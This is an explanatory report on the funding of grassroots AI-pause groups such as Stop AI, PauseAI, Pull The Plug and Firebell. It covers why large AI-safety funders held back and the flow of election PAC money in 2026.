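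ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that the jury did not accept that fear of superintelligence justified breaking the law. Kaufmyn's lawyers had also tried to call Altman as a witness. A member of the defence team served him with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre in November 2025, but a court cancelled it the next month. The 2024 plan therefore led to a trial, but not to an acquittal or, as far as is known, to any testimony from Altman.

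Most of the publicity came after Kaufmyn lost at trial. About 20 members attended the press conference on the trial's first day, and Gazetteer SF was the only outlet to send a reporter in response to the group's press release. Kaufmyn, 69, made news in several countries when she reported to jail in August 2026 to serve 14 days. Jordan's Al Bawaba published *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026), and IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) also called her the first person to go to jail for an anti-AI protest.

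Kaufmyn's sentence brought Stop AI, a poor organisation, publicity that cost it little beyond any legal fees. PauseAI US would have to pay a media officer for months to get as much coverage. Kaufmyn bore the punishment, and a campaign can repeat the tactic only as long as it finds people willing to go to jail. It is not known whether the coverage brought in donations.

Others have begun to use similar tactics. In August 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that police had removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after they occupied it for two hours. If students can organise this without a funded group behind them, money is not the main limit on civil disobedience.

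### Newer groups

Gates's November 2026 round-up is a guide to grassroots AI safety groups, including newer ones, for donors and volunteers. Most of the groups wrote their own entries, so any budget or funding gap stated in those entries is part of an appeal for money. Nobody has independently verified the claims. An anonymous co-author helped assemble the round-up, and a listing does not imply endorsement.

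Pull The Plug, a British group, asks for something milder than a pause. According to its *About Us* page, the group is not against AI but wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies and carry out their decisions. In these assemblies, ordinary people hear from experts before deciding. If the government refuses, the group says it will set up an assembly itself, which could be expensive. Climate Assembly UK, which parliamentary committees commissioned in 2019, cost about £520,000, most of it paid by two foundations. The same amount would fund PauseAI UK for five years.

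Pull The Plug takes donations through a crowdfunding site. One of its five listed team members both campaigns and raises money from memberships, foundations and individuals, whereas PauseAI planned to hire a fundraising director only if its budget reached about $1 million. Pull The Plug does not state its budget, its legal form or whether it pays the team.

Pull The Plug campaigns about jobs, communities and the environment, so it could appeal to foundations that have never funded AI safety. It may also have reason to avoid AI safety's usual donors. The forum writer who recommended giving to Stop AI warned that people campaigning against AI's present harms distrust large gifts from the technology industry. The writer knew of one organisation that had cut ties with AI safety funders after a fund cancelled a promised grant.

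Evitable, a nonprofit founded by AI researcher David Krueger, is closer to Stop AI, whose press coordinator described the two groups as loosely affiliated. Krueger spoke outside City Hall on the first day of Kaufmyn's trial and urged people to take direct, nonviolent action. There is no direct evidence that Evitable has given Stop AI money, and Evitable's budget and donors are unknown.

Firebell was still a proposal in late November 2026. Its founder, Grace, described it in *Memo* (2026) as a membership group that people would join by endorsing a statement that AI is an emergency and a dire threat to humanity. Members would "make noise" to recruit others, for example by talking to their families at Thanksgiving or ringing bells outside AI labs. They would share ideas in a private forum and perhaps compete on leaderboards for bringing in new members.

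Joining Firebell would require an endorsement, but the memo does not mention dues, so members would not automatically bring in money as they do in PauseAI's French chapter. However, volunteers could run most of it cheaply. Grace also hopes a fixed statement will make it easier to keep the message consistent. That could prevent the sort of argument over wording that preceded Stop AI's split, though members would still have to agree on the statement, which Grace had not yet written at the time.

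### Does scarcity make groups timid?

Gates argues that there is probably only a short time left to slow AI down, and that grassroots groups have too little money to use it well. A lack of money limits what groups can buy and can also give them a "scarcity mindset", which was only partly evident in PauseAI US's plans for 2024. Because donations take time to arrive and produce results, Gates thinks they are needed within weeks, not months.

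A group has a scarcity mindset only if it can afford something but holds back. PauseAI said it needed half a million in new funding before it would hire a policy director. It had about €90,000 in the bank at the time, so it was holding off mostly because it could not afford the hire.

PauseAI's other plans fit the argument better. It planned to hire only one organiser if no more money came in. It could have hired two or three people for several months and tried to use their work to raise more, but that would have been a gamble much like the one the Center for AI Policy lost.

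Stop AI is the clearest counterexample, because it planned to confront one of the world's most valuable AI companies when one of the group's own founders reportedly had no money to lose in a lawsuit. Having little to lose may have made the group bolder. An organisation with a payroll, an office and a large grant has more to lose from a lawsuit, and its funder can object. More money might therefore make some protest groups more cautious about confrontation but let them be more ambitious in other ways.

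Lack of money probably does the most harm in those other ways. A volunteer can sit in a doorway for an afternoon, but the group also needs someone to answer the phone, keep the accounts and follow up with the people who came. Gazetteer SF found that Stop AI had little online presence and that its organisers were hard to reach, and Kaufmyn blamed the low turnout at the press conference partly on short notice. A paid coordinator could have helped with all of this, and it is not clear that the group lacked the will to do it.

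Caution can also be a sensible response to unreliable income. FLI's grant let PauseAI hire a professional team, but within about a year the team was facing closure. A group that has seen this happen has good reason to turn down an expensive opportunity, even with money in the bank, and one large gift would not change that. A donor who promised the same sum over three years would do more to make ambitious plans safe. But if Gates is right about the urgency, money that arrives in the third year may come too late.

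## Why larger funders held back, and where new money went

Pause groups have been short of money even though the AI safety field is well funded. Grantmakers and donor advisers directed roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025, while the largest grant to any PauseAI group that year was about $500,000. People in the field give five explanations: funders are politically cautious, fear that advocacy will backfire, think these particular groups are weak, prefer research, or are influenced by their investments in AI companies. Funders publish many of the grants they make but not the applications they reject, so outsiders can check only parts of each explanation.

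### Political caution

Elmore told EA Forum voters in 2024 that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, would not fund PauseAI US "for political reasons". She presented this as a strength, saying it left the group independent of the AI companies and the largest funder. Her statement is the only evidence for the claim, and she did not say what the political reasons were, how she knew them or whether PauseAI US had ever applied.

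A 2024 decision by Good Ventures is better evidence of caution. The funder chose to leave several areas that together received less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. Todd's own list of these areas, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, includes many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether AI systems can have experiences, outreach to high school students, and the community around LessWrong, including MIRI. Pause groups are not on the list, and there is no sign that Good Ventures had ever funded them.

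In an online discussion of the decision, Moskovitz said that grants took attention and caused him stress as well as using his money, and that he found this harder to accept for causes he was unsure about. He gave his national political work as an example of something he believed in enough to accept the risk, though it made him anxious about retribution.

The withdrawal probably hurt the pause groups indirectly. As a recommender in SFF's 2024 round, Todd saw how it affected organisations that Good Ventures had dropped or would not fully fund. He guessed that many of them had access to only about a quarter of philanthropic AI safety money, and estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others did. SFF gave $19 million, more than the $5 million to $15 million it had planned, but Todd says this still did not fill the gaps. PauseAI US, which received nothing in that round,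 was competing with established organisations that had just lost their main donor.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites some conservative policy groups as an example of promising opportunities that may not suit Good Ventures. It also argues that policy groups benefit from donors who fit their audience, so a group working on European policy should have identifiably European funders. That would give an American foundation a reason not to fund a campaign in Brussels or London, even one it thought was good.

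Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, has written on the EA Forum that most guesses he sees about why the funder declined a grant are wrong. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, though he called the boundaries fuzzy. Political considerations have therefore ruled out some grants, but neither he nor Coefficient Giving mentions pause campaigns, whose demand is not tied to either American party.

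Grant records show that Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy have funded some advocacy. Good Ventures made a significant grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies Congress for moderate bills. Open Philanthropy's grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $580,236 for advocacy by Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian group. If they reject some groups on political grounds, those grounds must therefore concern what the groups ask for or how they campaign.

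### The danger of backfiring

A failed research project usually wastes only money and time, but failed advocacy can make things worse. Funders worry that it could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that nobody can later repeal. The former Center for AI Policy employee shares some of these worries and notes that Congress has historically repealed fewer than one law in full per two-year term.

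The former employee answers that a bill can include an expiry date or require Congress to renew it, and that critics should say which clause they fear. This answer works for a detailed bill such as the Center for AI Policy's, but it is harder to apply to a protest movement, which does not write the law that politicians pass in response to it.

Some funders also think that weak advocates use up the little time legislators have for AI. A congressional staff member may have only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, according to Green-Lowe, so a bad meeting could waste much of that time. The former employee doubts that groups with the same goal compete in this way, and points out that Representative Foster went to other AI safety events after touring the group's student exhibits. But Foster is only one legislator, and he may have gone to those events anyway.

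The usual reply to the worry about polarisation is that AI will become political whatever safety advocates do. When a reader raised the worry during PauseAI US's 2024 appeal, just after Donald Trump's re-election, Elmore answered that the group was bipartisan and that companies would fight for public opinion in any case, so leaving the campaigning to them would not help. This is a good reason for somebody to campaign, but it does not show that street protests make the issue less partisan.

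By 2026 AI had become political, even though some funders had stayed away from advocacy to keep it out of party politics. Technology investors and safety advocates were spending tens of millions of dollars on opposite sides of the midterm elections. Trump's allies had begun attacking Anthropic and safety advocates connected with effective altruism, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The pause groups had too little money to have contributed much to this division. This outcome doesn't show whether larger campaigns in 2023 would have deepened the divide or given both parties a common position. The risk of AI becoming partisan seems a better reason to choose groups that work with both parties than to fund none.

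### Doubts about particular groups

Funders may have thought the groups were not good enough. People familiar with AI safety funding blamed the Center for AI Policy's closure mainly on its own shortcomings, such as hiring too quickly. The former employee came to believe that few funders oppose advocacy altogether, but that many set a standard very few groups can meet.

Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, has said something similar about conservative policy groups. He wrote that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for such groups, but that his team had found only a few worth recommending despite years of searching. A critic replied that the team did not know most of the people who could do the work, partly because of the funder's earlier choices.

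Outsiders cannot settle such arguments without knowing what standard the funders apply. Green-Lowe claims that most AI governance grants have no formal standard. He had spent five years helping to run annual grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. The organisers used a written scoring sheet, with up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as a programme had promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance, and they published the scores. By contrast, no AI safety funder told him how many amended bills, press mentions or meetings it expected from the Center for AI Policy for $2 million.

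Green-Lowe sent a draft of this criticism to the five largest institutional donors a week before he published it. He says that several corrected details and that none of the corrections changed his main point.

A scoring sheet would be harder to write for lobbying than for housing, because nobody can count averted catastrophes. The groups may well have deserved some of their rejections, but the public cannot check this because the funders have not published their reasons.

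Successful applications are more informative. FLI gave six-figure grants to both PauseAI and PauseAI US, so at least one experienced funder thought they were worth supporting. However, FLI had called for a pause too, so it was already sympathetic to their goal.

Larger funders may never have properly assessed some groups. Todd writes that Open Philanthropy is so large and so short of staff that it can easily miss new organisations that need less than $250,000. PauseAI's international body was below that level until 2026, and PauseAI US spent $249,095 in 2024. Open Philanthropy's technical safety team had three grant investigators for more than $140 million of grants in 2025, or about $47 million each. Its policy team may have had a lighter workload, but staff who work at that scale have little reason to spend a week on a $100,000 grant.

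### A preference for research

Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy was very uncertain about how large the risk from AI is, when the worst of it might arrive and what would reduce it. It had therefore spent most of its AI money on training people and building basic knowledge, and less on advocacy for specific measures. A group that demands one particular treaty is a poor fit for a funder that is unsure which measures would help.

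lukeprog's personal views are more sympathetic to campaigners than this policy suggests. He calls a lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, and thinks people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should say so loudly and repeatedly. But he credits most of the concrete progress to dozens of people who worked behind the scenes for years, for example on government AI safety institutes and chip export controls. A funder who holds both views could welcome a protest movement and still spend nearly all of their money on other work.

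Advocates have tried to measure the imbalance.

| Measure | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers per advocate in US AI governance | 3 | Green-Lowe's estimate of full-time staff |
| The same ratio | 5 | The former employee's view that 3 is too low |
| Academic-style thinkers per political advocate on grantmaking teams | 4 | Green-Lowe's review of grantmakers' backgrounds |
| Direct advocacy's share of published AI safety grants | Under 2% | The former employee's look through public grant lists, without a full calculation |
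| Direct advocacy's share of all AI safety funding | About 2.5% | A best guess by someone familiar with the field, allowing for unpublished grants and individual gifts |

The last figure is the source of the common claim that less than 3% of AI safety money goes to advocacy, but it is very uncertain. The former employee gave a 90% confidence range of 1% to 15% for the share, and put total spending on AI safety at $400 million to $2 billion a year. At the extremes of those ranges, advocacy would get as little as $4 million or as much as $300 million a year. If total spending is $800 million, the best guess, 2.5% is $20 million. The main funders directed roughly $550 million in 2025, and 2.5% of that is about $14 million.

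The estimate covers direct lobbying of the kind a 501(c)(4) does. It mostly leaves out protests, public education and local organising, which make up much of the PauseAI groups' work. A broader definition would raise advocacy's share only slightly, because the pause groups' budgets are small.

Fewer people may apply for money to lobby than to do research, and one lobbyist can use the ideas of many researchers, so the low share does not prove that funders are biased. Green-Lowe answers that a dozen good proposals already exist and nobody is turning them into bills, so another paper adds little. The former employee also counts more than ten fellowships that prepare people for AI safety research and none that leads directly into advocacy. Philanthropy pays for much of this training, so the shortage of advocates partly results from funders' earlier choices.

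Funders' preference for research explains why campaigns of any kind got little money, but not why most of that money went to professional lobbying groups.

### Investments in AI companies

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, and both he and Moskovitz later invested in Anthropic. Tallinn has summed up his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. Chen suspects that Moskovitz, like Tallinn, is still heavily exposed to AI. A halt to training more capable models would probably reduce the value of the donors' holdings. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president.

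Critics rarely accuse either man of greed, since both are giving away large parts of their fortunes. One forum reader suggested a subtler effect, like that of newspaper owners hiring journalists who already share their outlook. Everyone is sincere, and nobody needs to give orders. Similarly, a donor who thinks AI companies can act responsibly may choose advisers who see a pause campaign as premature.

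A commenter on the PauseAI US appeal replied that Tallinn generally does not vote on SFF grants, and the commenter would have been surprised if conflicts of interest were the reason. This is only a partial defence, because Tallinn can shape the results without voting through his control over the recommenders' influence and the final amounts.

Published grants are evidence against the simplest version of the charge. Tallinn co-founded FLI and has funded MIRI through SFF, and both organisations support halting some AI development. Muehlhauser has called the companies' safety precautions inadequate and published examples of the funder's staff and grantees criticising the companies. This evidence doesn't rule out a bias that affects only close decisions.

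The largest known gifts to the PauseAI groups fit the critics' view. They came from FLI, which received $665 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, and from Colbourn, who gave in bitcoin. But two donors are too few to show that the critics are right, and Tallinn has suggested that FLI's approach to investing is similar to his own.

The preference for research is the best supported of the five explanations, because it appears in both the grant lists and the funder's description of itself. Political limits are documented for conservative advocacy but not for pause campaigns. The quality explanation rests only on the word of funders who do not publish their reasons, and the accusation of bias comes mostly from people who wanted them to spend differently. A funder could also have had several reasons at once. If it already preferred research and worried about a backlash, it would need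 little further doubt to turn down a small protest group.

### Election money in 2026

Large sums first flowed into AI advocacy in 2026, mostly through groups that try to influence elections. Many of these groups use super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Public First Action is the largest group on the safety side. It is a bipartisan 501(c)(4) whose founders include Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, and it has ties to three committees, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. By the end of June it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. That is almost as much as SFF recommended for all causes from 2023 to 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million at the start and had added nothing since, so about three quarters of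 the total came from other donors, whom the group does not have to name.

| Group | Money | Known backers | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | More than $80m raised by the end of June | Anthropic ($20m) | Elect candidates of both parties who support safeguards and oversight |
| Guardrails Alliance | $11.7m raised by mid-October | Technology workers | Support regulation and oppose candidates backed by Leading the Future |
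| Leading the Future | Launched in 2025 with more than $100m; $28.4m spent by mid-October | Andreessen Horowitz, Ron Conway, Greg Brockman | Discourage regulation of AI |

Safety groups and individual donors had together spent $48 million on races by mid-October, Curi reported. The individuals included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, as well as Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in effective altruism in New York. Eliosoff started giving after seeing Leading the Future's fundraising, because he did not want AI companies to gain the influence over candidates that the crypto industry had in 2024. Other donors gave Curi similar reasons, saying they worried less about any particular policy than about candidates being too frightened to speak.

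Their opponents were struggling by then. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Brockman, OpenAI's president, had withdrawn a second gift of $25 million after the company's staff protested. Leading the Future had spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Meanwhile, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety, and a new committee, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending.

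There is no evidence that any of this money reached a pause group. Public First Action asks for safety, transparency and stronger oversight, which is closer to what the Center for AI Policy wanted than to a halt. Stewart also said its goals include keeping advanced technology away from China, whereas the PauseAI groups want China to sign a treaty. Tax law is another obstacle, because it requires PauseAI US, as a charity, to stay out of elections.

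Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, while da Rui and Fournes were appealing for money to keep PauseAI open. At that rate of $2 million a day, Public First Action would have taken less than four hours to raise what PauseAI needed to survive for a year.

Donors evidently did not object to political advocacy when it had an opponent and a deadline. An election has both, and donors can see within months whether a candidate won. A movement preparing for a treaty has no such deadline. The two kinds of campaign may also have competed for the same people, since effective altruists had been among Elmore's first supporters.

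Pause groups could still benefit from the elections without receiving any money. Hashim and Irwin reported that in October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI. Candidates risk less by taking such a position when they expect financial support against industry attacks. But this does not help the groups pay salaries. In late November, after the vote, Gates wrote that grassroots advocacy was arguably still the most underfunded area in AI safety, given its urgency and potential.

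### Expected giving by AI company employees

A much larger source of money may follow. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give nearly $40 billion annually. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, compared this sum to four or five Gates Foundations and said it would be less than 10% of all American giving (interview in Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

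Part of the money depends on public pledges. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. These pledges are not legally binding, but they were worth about $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Other employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic has promised to match those gifts. Chen notes that the company had listed by late November. Employees usually can't sell shares until some months after a listing, so most of the effect would come in 2027 or later.

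Even a small share of the $40 billion would greatly increase the pause groups' budgets, without funders having to change their preferences very much. If a tenth went to AI safety and funders kept to the estimated 2.5% for lobbying, lobbying would receive $100 million a year, twice what ControlAI has asked for. Both percentages are guesses, and established lobbying groups would probably get most of the money.

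How employees give will affect which groups benefit. Many will probably put shares into donor-advised funds. PauseAI US, as a charity, can receive money from these funds more easily than ControlAI's American arm can. Donors can also leave money in them for years, so it may arrive too late to help a group with two months of funding left.

Some campaigners expect to get almost nothing. One argued on the EA Forum that people who made their fortunes at Anthropic will fund technical research alongside the companies and shut out those who think Anthropic itself is reckless. Employees of AI companies did give money in the elections to oppose Leading the Future, which is some evidence against this. But they gave it to candidates who favour regulation, which Anthropic also supports. Paying for a campaign to halt their employer's main work would be a bigger step, although PauseAI UK says that some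 of its potential donors who want to stay anonymous work at AI companies.

The money could also disappear. Chen asked people with knowledge of the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One answered that Claude's estimate was 10% and that their own guess would have been higher. Stan sees a broader problem: independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices. A pause campaign funded this way would probably make its donors much poorer if it succeeded, though it would then need their money less.

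### Changes at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving is likely to handle part of the new wealth. Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, although Berger says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". According to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. By September 2026, it was on track for $2 billion that year.

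Coefficient Giving has also become less dependent on one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that other donors provided over $200 million of the 2025 total, or up to a fifth. It changed its name that year to signal this. Good Ventures' restrictions do not apply to these donors, and Coefficient Giving says it can usually offer them AI safety projects two to five times as cost-effective as the next ones on Good Ventures' list. In October 2025 it was advising more than 20 individuals who gave significant amounts to the field.

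A pause group that Good Ventures will not support could in theory find a donor this way, but it would still have to convince the same staff, who choose which projects to recommend. The new donors are a real opportunity if the staff turned the group down for political reasons on Good Ventures' behalf, but very little has changed if the staff doubted the group's quality or preferred research.

Good Ventures relaxed some of its limits in October 2025. It said it would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case, and it became open again to funding research on whether AI systems have moral status. It had left or declined to enter these areas in 2024. It announced no similar change for pause campaigns, and there is no sign that it has funded any of them since.

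In 2026 Coefficient Giving also began looking for new organisations through *Project Tailwind*, which invites founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives and take on critical problems "that no one owns". This could suit someone who wanted to build a successor to the Center for AI Policy, but it is a less obvious fit for an existing group that needs money for next month's wages.

Longview Philanthropy may be a better prospect, although it turned down the Center for AI Policy in 2025. Longview directed over $50 million that year and listed US policy advocacy among the underfunded priorities its AI team had supported. It is expected to direct about seven times as much in 2026. It does not publish most of its grants, so it could already be funding a pause group.
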